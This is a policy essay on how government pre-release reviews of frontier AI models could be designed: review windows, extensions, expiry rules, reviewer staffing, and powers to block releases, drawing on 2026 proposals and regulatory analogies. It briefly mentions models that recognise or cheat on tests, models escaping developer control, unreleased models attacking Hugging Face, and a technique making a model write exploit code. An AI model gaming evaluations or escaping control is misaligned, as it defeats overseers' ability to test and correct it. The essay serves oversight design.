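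The certificate should also identify one frozen version of the model, including its weights, system prompt (the standing instructions the developer gives the model), tools and safeguards. The developer may keep working on a later version but can't replace the one under review without telling the reviewer. Any further training, new tool or weaker safeguard should normally restart the clock, because each could make earlier results misleading. Otherwise a developer could submit an unfinished model to start the clock and send the finished one in the last week.

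The rule should be more lenient when the developer fixes a flaw the reviewer has found. If every repair delayed the release by another month, the developer would have a reason to leave the flaw alone until after the launch. The reviewer should instead get whatever remains of the window or five business days, whichever is longer, to test the repair and check that it hasn't broken anything else. AISI needed this kind of time to verify GPT-5.5's updated safeguards. The reviewer should decide whether a change is only a repair, since further training that fixes one flaw can also change how a model behaves elsewhere.

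### How many days

The proposals are easier to compare in business days. The conversions below multiply calendar days by five-sevenths and ignore public holidays.

| Proposal | Period as stated | Business days | How the period works |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (2025) | At least 20 business days | 20 | A minimum for most model evaluations |
| Early draft of the US executive order | 90 days | About 64 | The White House cut this before signing |
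| US executive order (June 2026) | Up to 30 days | Up to about 21 | A maximum, under a voluntary framework |
| Warner's Secure AI Act (July 2026) | At least 21 calendar days | 15 | Access before release, with no duty to wait for results |
| Warner's second bill (September 2026) | 45 days | About 32 | Review window |
| American AI Security Act (2026) | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | About 21, or 43 with the extension | Evaluation by the NSA |
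| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | 90 days | About 64 | Review of safeguards by a Commerce Department office |

A Republican senator blocked Warner's second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). The 2024 bill came from a bipartisan group of senators and combined its long window with a "presumption of approval" (FedScoop, *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce*, 2024).

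The EU's 20 business days and the US order's 30 calendar days are about the same length, but the EU figure is a minimum and the US figure a maximum. A developer could give the US government access for two days and still be within the order's "up to 30 days". Hayes and colleagues report that the US period was cut from 90 days and note that the order imposes no penalty on a developer that does not participate.

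The European figure comes from the safety and security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Charnock and colleagues put it as "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations". The word "most" leaves a developer room to argue that its case is different. The figure also covers only how long evaluators should have, so a commitment based on it still needs to bar the developer from releasing the model while they work. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers have a strong reason to do so. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will assume that a company that follows the code is complying with the AI Act.

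The code also allows exceptions to outside evaluation, and the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two. A developer may skip the evaluation if it can show that the model is "similarly safe" to another that has already been shown to comply, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. Both exceptions are sensible in principle, because repeating a month of tests on a nearly identical model wastes scarce staff time, and a rule can't supply qualified evaluators where there are none. But a developer could fail to find an evaluator by asking late or offering terms that nobody would accept. Any rule that copies the second exception should therefore require the developer to disclose whom it asked, when, and on what terms.

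None of these documents shows that its number is right. An invented example can at least show what extra days buy. Suppose that a model has one serious flaw and that a review team needs, on average, 10 working days of effort to find it. If the team has the same chance of finding it on each day that it remains hidden, the chance that the team has found it after t working days is

1 − exp(−t/10).

The chance of success comes to 39% after 5 days, 78% after 15, 86% after 20 and 96% after 32, which is roughly the length of Warner's second window. The first day adds 9.5 percentage points, but the twenty-first adds only 1.3.

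When to stop depends on what is at stake. Let p be the probability that the flaw exists, L the damage it would do if the developer released the model with it, and c the cost of waiting another working day. A further day is worth it as long as the expected damage it prevents is greater than its cost:

(pL/10) × exp(−t/10) > c.

The best window is therefore

t = 10 × ln(pL/10c).

In the first section's example, waiting cost the developer $3 million per calendar day, or $4.2 million per working day. If there is a one-in-ten chance of a flaw that would do $3 billion of damage, pL is $300 million and the best window is 10 × ln(300/42), or about 20 working days. Doubling the damage adds only about 7 working days, so people who disagree widely about how dangerous a model is might still choose similar windows.

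Several assumptions behind this calculation are doubtful. If the team spends its first 4 days setting up, the chance of finding the flaw falls to 10% in a 5-day review and 80% in a 20-day one. Flaws also vary in how long they take to find. If half take 2 days on average and the other half take 18, the average is still 10 days, but a 5-day review now finds 58% of them and a 20-day review 84%. This variation may be why short reviews, such as AISI's six hours with GPT-5.5, can do better than expected, though long ones are still needed.

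Some flaws may be impossible to find with the reviewer's access. If that is true of three in ten flaws, a 20-day review would find about 61% of them all, and no review of any length would find more than 70%. Better access would then help more than extra weeks. More staff can also replace some time, although some tests take the model several days regardless of team size. In the simplest version of the example, a team twice as productive would have a 63% chance of finding the flaw in 5 days.

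With so little evidence, 20 business days is a reasonable minimum for a model with substantial new capabilities. A reviewer that finishes early should be able to end the window.

### Pauses and extensions

If someone could pause the clock at will, the review would have no fixed length. Only the reviewer should be able to pause it, and only when something under the developer's control prevents the work, such as a broken connection to the model or a missing file. The pause should start when the reviewer tells the developer about the problem and end when the developer fixes it. If the reviewer's software breaks, the clock should keep running.

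The developer shouldn't be able to pause the review, because it could then interrupt tests that were going badly. It can always withdraw the model, work on it and resubmit it, which starts a new review window.

Extensions also need a limit. The American AI Security Act allows one extension of 30 days, which would double the review. Warner's July bill doesn't say what happens if testing is unfinished after 21 days, and it has no process for settling disagreements about the results, according to King & Spalding. A commitment that sets a review of 20 business days could let the reviewer extend it once, by up to 10 business days, if the reviewer explains why in writing at least 5 days before the deadline.

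The permitted reasons should be specific, such as a serious finding that the reviewer hasn't been able to confirm, test results that are unreliable because the model recognised the tests or cheated, or important material that the developer sent late. General unease about a model isn't enough, because a nervous reviewer could feel that about every release.

The hardest case is a reviewer that needs more time because it is short of staff. Refusing the extra time means some government reviews will end unfinished, but granting it would let a government delay every new model by cutting its reviewer's budget, even if nobody had found anything wrong. It seems better to hire outside help or set a longer window from the start.

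If a rival releases a model during the review, as in the first section's example, the review period shouldn't automatically get shorter. But the reviewer then has reason to check first whether the developer's model is more dangerous than the rival's. If it isn't, the reviewer can finish early.

### Deadlines in drug regulation

Senator Mark Warner has compared pre-release testing of AI with safety standards for drugs and cars (Office of Senator Mark Warner, July 2026). Drug regulation also provides some of the best evidence of how deadlines affect reviewers. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which works to deadlines for deciding on their applications.

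*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examined the timing of FDA approvals of new drugs since 1950. Once review deadlines took effect, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. Among drugs submitted from January 1993 onwards, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. They also had 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

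An odds ratio of 5.5 is very large. If 2% of the other drugs were eventually withdrawn, about 10% of those approved just before a deadline would be. But safety withdrawals are rare, so the estimate was imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8), and moving a few drugs from one group to the other could change it a great deal.

In reply, FDA officials argued that the data contained errors and that, once they corrected the errors, the link with safety problems was no longer statistically significant. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected their data and reran the analysis. Some estimates changed, but the researchers maintained that the association held.

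*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards. It also studied the FDA's committees of outside advisers, and suggested that deadlines may harm decisions by cutting short the discussion late in a review.

Neither study could assign drugs to approval dates at random. Difficult applications probably take longer to review, so they may be more likely both to reach the deadline and to cause problems later, even if nobody rushed. The bunching of approvals near the deadline is more credible than any estimate of the harm. We also can't infer much about AI from the size of the effect, since drug reviews last for months and an entire AI review may take only four weeks.

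Still, a drafter can guard against a last-minute rush with little downside. The reviewer could give the developer its preliminary findings halfway through, which would leave both sides ten business days to argue about them and test fixes. Allowing a single extension also helps, because a reviewer with a worrying result on day 19 doesn't have to choose between ignoring it and missing the deadline. Several developers may submit models in the same week, so the reviewer should also publish how many reviews it can run at once.

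### What waiting costs

A 20-business-day window can delay a release by less than 20 business days, because the review can run while the developer prepares its computers, documents and customers for the launch. If that preparation takes 15 business days after the model is final, the review adds only 5. The burden is much greater for a developer that normally keeps changing its model until the night before release, since the freeze makes it stop a month earlier. Those last changes may include safety improvements.

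Customers bear some of the burden too. Hayes and colleagues point out that if the next model fixes a known security flaw in the current one, a 30-day hold can leave companies exposed to the flaw for another month although the fix already exists. Smaller companies may have to spend engineers' time on workarounds. But a delay that applies to everyone doesn't put customers at a disadvantage against their competitors, unless a competitor gets the model early as a trusted partner.

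A predictable delay is easier to accept than an unpredictable one. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that five Democratic senators, including Warner, complained in August 2026 about the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable" restrictions on advanced models. They warned that customers who feared sudden interruptions might turn to Chinese models that anyone can download. Opponents of AI regulation also worry about China, but they fear that any restriction would give it an advantage. Their argument is strongest if a Chinese developer is only weeks behind. A fixed review window addresses the senators' complaint fairly well, but it addresses the opponents' objection only if the review finds enough to justify the lost time.

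The strongest case for a short window comes from models that help defenders. A model that is good at breaking into software is usually also good at finding the holes that need repair. If it could help defenders find 50 serious holes a week, a four-week review would postpone 200 repairs. That delay matters more if attackers already have a comparable model, because each week of waiting helps them. If they don't, the review may keep them from getting the most dangerous tool, while defenders lose only time they can make up later.

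The reviewer often won't know which of these is true on the first day. A commitment could therefore let the reviewer approve limited access for defenders after the first ten business days if it has found nothing alarming by then. The June order identifies rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models. Such access counts as a release under the definition above, so it needs an explicit exception, with a named list of users and monitoring of their use. The list should be short, because each hospital or utility on it is another place from which someone could steal access.

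## Decide what happens when the deadline passes

A reviewer may still be running tests on the last day of the review window, so a commitment needs an expiry rule that settles what happens if the window ends without a decision. The rule could allow the developer to release the model (deemed approval) or block the release (deemed refusal). It could instead extend the deadline automatically, with the reviewer explaining the delay in public, or pass the decision to a higher authority.

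The default outcome determines who gains from delay. If a model is approved automatically when the deadline passes, a developer can answer questions slowly and still get its release. A reviewer gains if release requires explicit approval, because it can then block a model without finding anything wrong with it. A voluntary scheme can avoid the problem. The US executive order of June 2026 expressly rejects mandatory licensing, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, so a developer can release its model whether or not the review is finished.

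### Deemed approval in the American AI Security Act

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the American AI Security Act with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, on November 10, 2026. The NSA would have full access to the model during a 30-day review and one possible 30-day extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Deployment would then "generally depend on implementing NSA recommendations", according to MeriTalk, but the developer could also deploy if the government failed to finish the required process in time.

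A recommendation could therefore hold up a release if it arrives on day 60, but might have no force if it arrives a day later. This gives the developer a reason to keep the NSA from finishing on time. Without refusing any request, the developer can deliver its training records in a form that takes a week to read, or submit two models at once. The rules on pauses and complete submissions in the previous section would stop the cruder tactics, but a reviewer can rarely prove that a slow reply was deliberate.

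Rep. Josh Gottheimer's own argument for mandatory review counts against deemed approval. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, he acknowledges that good actors worked quickly with the government after Anthropic announced Mythos, but warns that "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm". Deemed approval works well when developers cooperate like this, but it gives the biggest advantage to developers that don't.

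Officials can stall too. An administration that wants a model released but doesn't want to be responsible for approving it can let the deadline pass, so that no official will have signed an approval if the model later does serious harm.

The NSA could protect itself by sending a vague recommendation just before the deadline, such as that the developer should fix any serious weakness that further tests reveal. If the developer had to do that before release, the release could be delayed indefinitely despite deemed approval. The Commerce Department, which would write the regulations, should therefore require every recommendation to cite a finding and describe a step that the developer can complete.

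They should also define when a review is complete. If it is complete only once the NSA has checked the repairs, a developer could delay them until the deadline passes and release the model with the flaw still in it. It would be safer to count the review as complete when the NSA sends its recommendations, and to check the repairs in the extra days proposed in the previous section.

Gottheimer told CBS News (*N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*) that the government should test new models and say "'This is OK' or 'Make these changes'". Under a tight deadline, the government sometimes won't have finished testing in time to say either.

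Still, deemed approval gives the government a reason to hurry and protects a developer whose submission nobody has opened. An earlier Senate bill would have prohibited developers from deploying risky models, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), but it also offered them some protection of this kind through the "presumption of approval" mentioned above. That phrase could describe an expiry rule, or it could mean only that the government has to prove its case. A drafter should specify which is meant.

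### How applicants and states got round a one-year limit

American water law has had a form of deemed approval for decades. Under section 401 of the Clean Water Act, a company that needs a federal licence for a project that may discharge into the country's waters, such as a hydroelectric dam, must ask the state to certify that the project will meet water-quality requirements. The state can block the licence by refusing, or add conditions that become part of it. But if the state "fails or refuses to act" within "a reasonable period of time (which shall not exceed one year)", the federal agency can license the project without the state's certification.

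In practice, states often took much longer than the one-year limit. A state running out of time could threaten to refuse, and the applicant could avoid a refusal by withdrawing its request and refiling it, which everyone treated as starting a new year.

The practice reached the courts in a dispute over the power company PacifiCorp's dams on the Klamath River in Oregon and California. PacifiCorp's licence expired in 2006, and it kept operating the dams under annual licences on the old terms. In 2010 it reached a settlement with the two states and others, aimed at removing several of the dams. PacifiCorp agreed to withdraw and resubmit its certification requests every year so that the time limit never ran out, which it did by sending a short letter.

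The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation lies downstream, had not joined the settlement. It asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses dams, to declare that the states had lost their say by waiting too long. FERC refused because it thought such refiling could violate the spirit of the law but not its letter.

In *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. FERC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. sided with the tribe. It held that withdrawing and resubmitting the same request under an agreement to delay did not restart the one-year deadline, and that the states had failed to act by going along with the arrangement. The court noted that the requests had been ready for review for more than a decade. It did not decide whether withdrawing a request and filing a genuinely new one would restart the deadline.

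FERC later found that states had lost their right to decide in other cases, but in 2021 and 2022 two other appeals courts overturned some of those findings because the evidence did not show that the states had arranged the refiling. A state could still get another year if it merely accepted an applicant's own decision to withdraw and refile.

The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 2020 rule barred states from asking applicants to withdraw requests to restart the review period. Its 2023 rule dropped that ban and took no general position on refiling. The 2023 rule also set a default period of six months when the state and the federal agency had not agreed on one, and kept the one-year maximum.

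Some state agencies, including California's water board, were meanwhile refusing requests "without prejudice", which let applicants try again. In *Turlock Irrigation District v. FERC* (2022), the D.C. Circuit held that such a refusal counted as acting. A state could therefore keep its authority by refusing before the deadline, even if its main reason was that it wasn't ready to decide. The vague recommendation that the NSA might send on day 60 would work in much the same way.

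If a state misses its deadline under Section 401, a federal agency still has to decide whether to license the dam. Under the American AI Security Act, the developer decides whether to release the system if the NSA runs out of time.

The Klamath case also shows that the applicant and the reviewer may both prefer delay. PacifiCorp could keep generating electricity under the old terms, and the states could keep working towards removing the dams, which happened in 2023 and 2024. The tribe suffered much of the harm. An AI developer waiting to launch a new model has no similar reason to restart the review, but one whose model is already on the market might. If customers can keep using the model until a periodic review ends, the developer and an overworked reviewer could both be happy to restart the review every month.

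A drafter can prevent this by giving the reviewer only the days that remained at withdrawal if the developer resubmits the model unchanged, no matter who suggested withdrawing it. This avoids having to prove an agreement, which is where FERC's later cases failed. The reviewer should also publish each clock's start date, because outsiders can't object to a delay they don't know about.

### Deemed refusal

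Deemed refusal gives the developer a strong reason to cooperate, because it can't release the model until the reviewer has finished. But it tempts the reviewer to stall instead. An official who lets a dangerous model through may have to explain it to Congress, while few people will notice if a delay keeps a harmless one off the market for two months. The official can stall by asking for another document or by not replying. The developer's rivals also gain from each extra week and may urge officials to be more thorough.

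American chemical regulation has used both rules. Before 2016, a manufacturer could generally start making a new chemical if the EPA's review period, normally 90 days, ended without any action. Congress then amended the Toxic Substances Control Act so that the manufacturer must wait for the EPA to make a finding about the chemical's risk. The EPA has often missed the 90-day limit since then, and manufacturers have had to wait. Under the old rule, a chemical could reach the market although nobody had decided that it was safe. The amendment ended that but did not provide the staff to make those decisions on time.

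A right of appeal can make deemed refusal fairer. In England, a local council normally has eight weeks to decide a planning application, or 13 for a major one. If it misses the deadline, the applicant can appeal to the national planning inspectors as if the council had refused. But these appeals can take months, and an AI model may be out of date by then. An appeal over a model would have to finish within perhaps ten business days, and the people hearing it would need technical staff and security clearances of their own.

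### Longer reviews and higher authorities

Under the third rule, a missed deadline automatically extends the review, but the reviewer must publicly explain the delay. This works well when the reviewer is nearly finished, but it gives the reviewer little reason to meet the first deadline, since the only penalty is some embarrassment. Without a limit on the number of extensions, the reviewer can keep delaying the release, which has the same effect as deemed refusal.

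In its explanation, the reviewer should say which tests are unfinished, why, and when they will end. It can do this only if it is allowed to publish, and CAISI lost that freedom in June 2026. The NSA would have a different problem, because describing an unconfirmed hacking ability might help attackers and would frighten the developer's customers. It could publish the kind of reason and the new date, and give the details privately to the developer and a congressional committee.

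A referral takes the decision away from the reviewer. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies that examines foreign purchases for security risks, can send a case it can't settle to the president, who has 15 days to decide. In December 2024 the committee failed to agree on the Japanese company Nippon Steel's bid for US Steel. President Biden, who had already said publicly that US Steel should remain American-owned, blocked the deal in January 2025. His successor allowed it that June, with conditions.

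If a missed deadline sends the decision to a senior official, whichever side expects a friendlier hearing there will be tempted to stall. A developer whose chief executive can call the White House may prefer a referral over an unfavourable report, and a reviewer may use a referral to avoid making an unpopular decision. It would help to name an official who doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill and to require written reasons for the decision. The reviewer should also have to give the official its provisional findings, so that the decision isn't based on politics alone.

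Extensions and referrals only postpone the hardest choice, though, because the second deadline can also pass and the senior official can also fail to decide. The rules still have to state whether the developer may release the system if no one makes a decision.

### When an unfinished review is worth finishing

Suppose, as an invented example, that a review needs another 16 working days and each day of delay costs society $12 million, for a total of $192 million. Let q be the probability that finishing the review would reveal a danger serious enough to block the release. Releasing the model with that danger would cause $10 billion in harm, all of which would be avoided if the reviewer found it first.

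Under deemed approval, the expected loss is q × $10 billion. Under deemed refusal, it is the $192 million that finishing costs. The two rules break even when

q = $192 million ÷ $10 billion = 1.92%.

Society should wait if q is higher than the break-even probability and let the release go ahead if it is lower. The break-even probability depends heavily on the size of the harm. It would rise to 19.2% if the harm were $1 billion and fall to about 0.19% if the harm were $100 billion. Halving the time needed to finish the review would also halve it. Nobody can measure q this precisely for a real model, but people can often agree on whether it is nearer to 0.1% or 10%.

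The amount of testing already done can matter more than any of this. In the previous section's example, a team had a 1 − exp(−t/10) chance of finding a flaw in t working days. Suppose that there was a 5% chance of a flaw at the start. If the team has tested the model properly for 20 days and found nothing, the chance that a flaw remains is

(0.05 × e⁻²) ÷ (0.95 + 0.05 × e⁻²) ≈ 0.7%.

Another 16 days of testing would find such a flaw about 80% of the time, so q is about 0.6% and the release should go ahead. If the model instead spent those 20 days in a queue, the chance of a flaw is still 5% and q is about 4%, so the release should wait. In this example, the break-even point is about eight days of testing.

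Neither deemed approval nor deemed refusal distinguishes between these two cases, but a good expiry rule easily could. The commitment could list a core set of tests in advance. If the reviewer has finished them by the deadline without a serious finding, silence would count as approval. Otherwise, the review would get one extension, with a public explanation, and the named official would then have five business days to decide. If the official also failed to decide, silence would count as refusal for models that had reached a dangerous-capability threshold and as approval for the rest. A developer refused by silence should be able to ask a court to order a decision. The case for a low threshold is stronger if $100 billion disasters are plausible and weaker if the government might act in bad faith.

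The $192 million is society's loss, which can be very different from the developer's. Suppose waiting costs the developer $400 million in profit, but $300 million of that goes to rivals whose products its customers use instead. Society loses the other $100 million, plus perhaps $92 million in benefits that users would have enjoyed beyond what they paid. Using the developer's figure in the calculation would give a break-even probability of 4%, about twice as high as it should be.

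The developer's share of the harm may be smaller still. If bankruptcy capped its owners' losses at $1 billion, they would rather release the model unless q was above 40%. The gap between 40% and 1.92% is the main reason not to let the developer decide what happens when a review is unfinished.

Society can also lose more than the developer, for instance when hospitals need the new model to repair their software. Society's loss is likely to be higher when the model is already in use. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how the US government caused two of America's most capable models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. People who had built those models into their work lost something they depended on, whereas a late launch mostly makes people wait for an improvement. The threshold for a silent no should therefore be higher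 in a periodic review than before a first release.

### What happens when the reviewer is understaffed

Under deemed approval, a government can end mandatory review without repealing it, by cutting the reviewer's budget and letting the deadlines pass. Deemed refusal is also flawed, because the same cut would stop releases.

CAISI is not yet equipped to handle many compulsory reviews. It had done about 40 evaluations by May 2026, fewer than two a month since 2023. A House draft from June 2026 would have given CAISI a formal basis in law and authorised $100 million a year for it in fiscal years 2027 to 2029 (FedScoop, *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). Its sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

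Even if Congress provided all of that money, only part of it would go to reviewing new American models. The text of H.R. 9363 that the House Science Committee published would also have the federal centre evaluate systems from foreign adversaries, look into security flaws and support work on voluntary standards. The American AI Security Act would instead assign its reviews to the NSA, which has the security clearances but also plenty of other work.

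Private evaluators could do some of the review work. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer argues that they can help developers but lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would rely on licensed private organisations, but its "assessment" covers a developer's safety framework, governance and handling of risk, so a developer could pass even if the model it is about to release is dangerous.

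A reviewer also needs more staff than its annual workload suggests, because models don't arrive evenly through the year. Suppose that developers submit 30 models a year at random times and that each review takes 20 of the year's 250 working days. (These figures are invented too.) On average, 30 × 20 ÷ 250 = 2.4 reviews are under way. Three teams could handle 37 reviews a year, which looks like enough. But the chance that a new model arrives to find at least three others already under review is

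1 − e⁻²·⁴ × (1 + 2.4 + 2.4²/2) ≈ 43%.

With five teams, the chance that all are busy falls to about 10%, although on average fewer than half would be working on a review. A budget office might see the idle teams as waste, but if they were cut, more models would be released untested under deemed approval.

Developers could pay for the spare teams. If each team costs $6 million a year, five cost $30 million, or $1 million for each review. The developer in the first section's example lost $3 million for every day it waited, so it should be willing to pay the fee if that saves even half a day in a queue. The FDA already charges more than $4 million for a full new drug application.

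Fees can make a reviewer too eager to please the companies that pay them, and the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the drug industry. Under the amended chemicals law, if the EPA misses its deadline, it must refund the manufacturer's fee but still finish the review. That is better than allowing the chemical before the review is done, but the threat of a refund also gives a reviewer a reason to sign off on the last day.

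An annual levy on every developer that trains a model above a compute threshold seems safer, because the reviewer would receive the same amount whether it approved a model, refused it or took an extra week. The law should let the reviewer spend the levy without a new appropriation each year. Otherwise Congress could collect the developers' money and still leave the reviewer without staff.

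## Give someone the power to hold a release, and price a breach

A reviewer can only advise, however many staff it has, unless somebody has the power to hold the model back. No US statute gives anyone a general power to hold back AI models, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to take two offline.

### How export controls took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of partners for defending computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12 barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own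 foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a licence "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, without explaining why the restrictions were necessary. The cause seems to have been a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the finding, and outsiders can't check its account without the government's evidence.

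The US government and AISI had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. If officials had asked for more time then, no customer would have lost access to anything they were already using.

On June 26, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again but kept the controls on Fable 5. In his letter, he mentioned, without elaborating, that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He also reserved the right to change the licence requirements again, as the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports. Four days later, he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on July 1 with a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's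 technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often.

*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) puts the shutdown at 18 days, while *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) puts it at 19. The controls lasted 18 days, from June 12 to June 30, according to Anthropic's dates, which match Lutnick's announcement in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Fox Business). But the public went without Fable 5 for 19 days, until July 1.

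The legal basis was untested. Lutnick relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule meant to keep exports from foreign military intelligence services, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests its supporters don't think Commerce has that authority yet.

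The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the court never decided whether the order was lawful. A government that stops a model for two or three weeks and then lifts the order may never have to defend its reasons in court.

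Other departments didn't have to approve the order either. It was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that Just Security says Commerce has used fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters don't need approval from the State, Defense or Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026). He denied that a phone call had prompted this letter and said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks.

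In the government's favour, it acted within three days of the launch. If the technique had exposed something much worse, a month-long procedure could have been disastrous.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, the same day as Lutnick's second letter. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the company first gave the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The Next Web (2026) reported that the government had approved each of the roughly 20 partners. The general release followed about two weeks later. OpenAI agreed to the restriction but argued that such a process keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders and shouldn't become "the long-term default".

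No order forced OpenAI to do this, but it had just watched a competitor lose two products in one evening. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools" at its disposal if they don't follow the voluntary path in the June executive order. OpenAI might have agreed without that threat, but the threat made it risky to refuse. De Mooy points out that nobody had defined when the review of GPT-5.6 began, what could justify extending it or what would happen when time ran out.

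### An agency, a court or a licensing body

A statute could let an agency block a model's release by its own order, require the agency to seek a court order, or forbid any release without a licence.

An agency order is the fastest way to hold a release. Officials can act on classified intelligence the same day, without first having to explain machine learning to a judge. But the officials who decide that a model is dangerous also decide what evidence is enough, and they usually answer to a president who may like or dislike the developer.

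A court has less reason to favour either side, and the agency has to show it some evidence. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day if the danger is urgent enough, and judges handle classified evidence in other kinds of case. But they lack technical knowledge, so they may defer to whichever expert sounds more certain, and an agency with an ambiguous test result may not bother to apply for an order.

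Under a licence, the developer can't release its model until it has shown officials that the model is acceptable. This suits models that could cause irreversible harm. But every covered model has to wait, including the harmless ones, and licensing, like deemed refusal, tempts officials to stall.

### What the 2026 proposals would do

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's model in an emergency. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, puts the Act's threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, with heavier duties for larger developers. The largest would have to hire government-licensed private auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary, according to *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026). The Secretary's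 orders could cover development and internal use as well as deployment, according to a summary by the bill tracker PolicyRisk. Provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days, and final ones would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed.

The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, so it could have applied to the unreleased OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face, if their developer and the auditors had recognised the danger in time. The Act would give the Secretary emergency power to stop a model, but as Sexton objects, it doesn't require anyone to decide before a launch whether the model should be released.

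Under Anthropic's draft bill, which the company confirmed on October 16, Commerce could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. No other federal agency could halt a model on its own, so the draft would rule out another letter like the one of June 12.

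Anthropic has an obvious interest in that last provision, but the draft is at least consistent with its argument on the day of the shutdown that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

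The threshold needs more work. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no recently disclosed incident has come near it, but the point is to act before one does. The bigger problem is that press accounts of the draft don't specify how likely the damage must be. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing $40 billion in damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, twice the threshold, yet a judge who required the harm to be more likely than not would refuse the order. A drafter should tell the judge to consider the size of the harm as well as its likelihood. Chemical weapons also seem to be missing from the list.

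Under the bill that Senate negotiators were drafting in September, the government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers would also have a "duty of care", meaning that they would have to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The negotiators hadn't settled how much power the government would get or who would run the safety tests, and they had published no text. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by September 29.

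Third Way offers two options, both requiring a decision before release. In the first, CAISI would review each frontier model and block any that failed. In the second, government-licensed independent verification organisations would do this, which might limit White House influence over the reviews. Sexton concedes that auditors paid by the developers could end up approving models without proper scrutiny, and that private companies would have more trouble getting classified information.

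| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what grounds | Check on the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Orders lapse unless the Secretary renews them |
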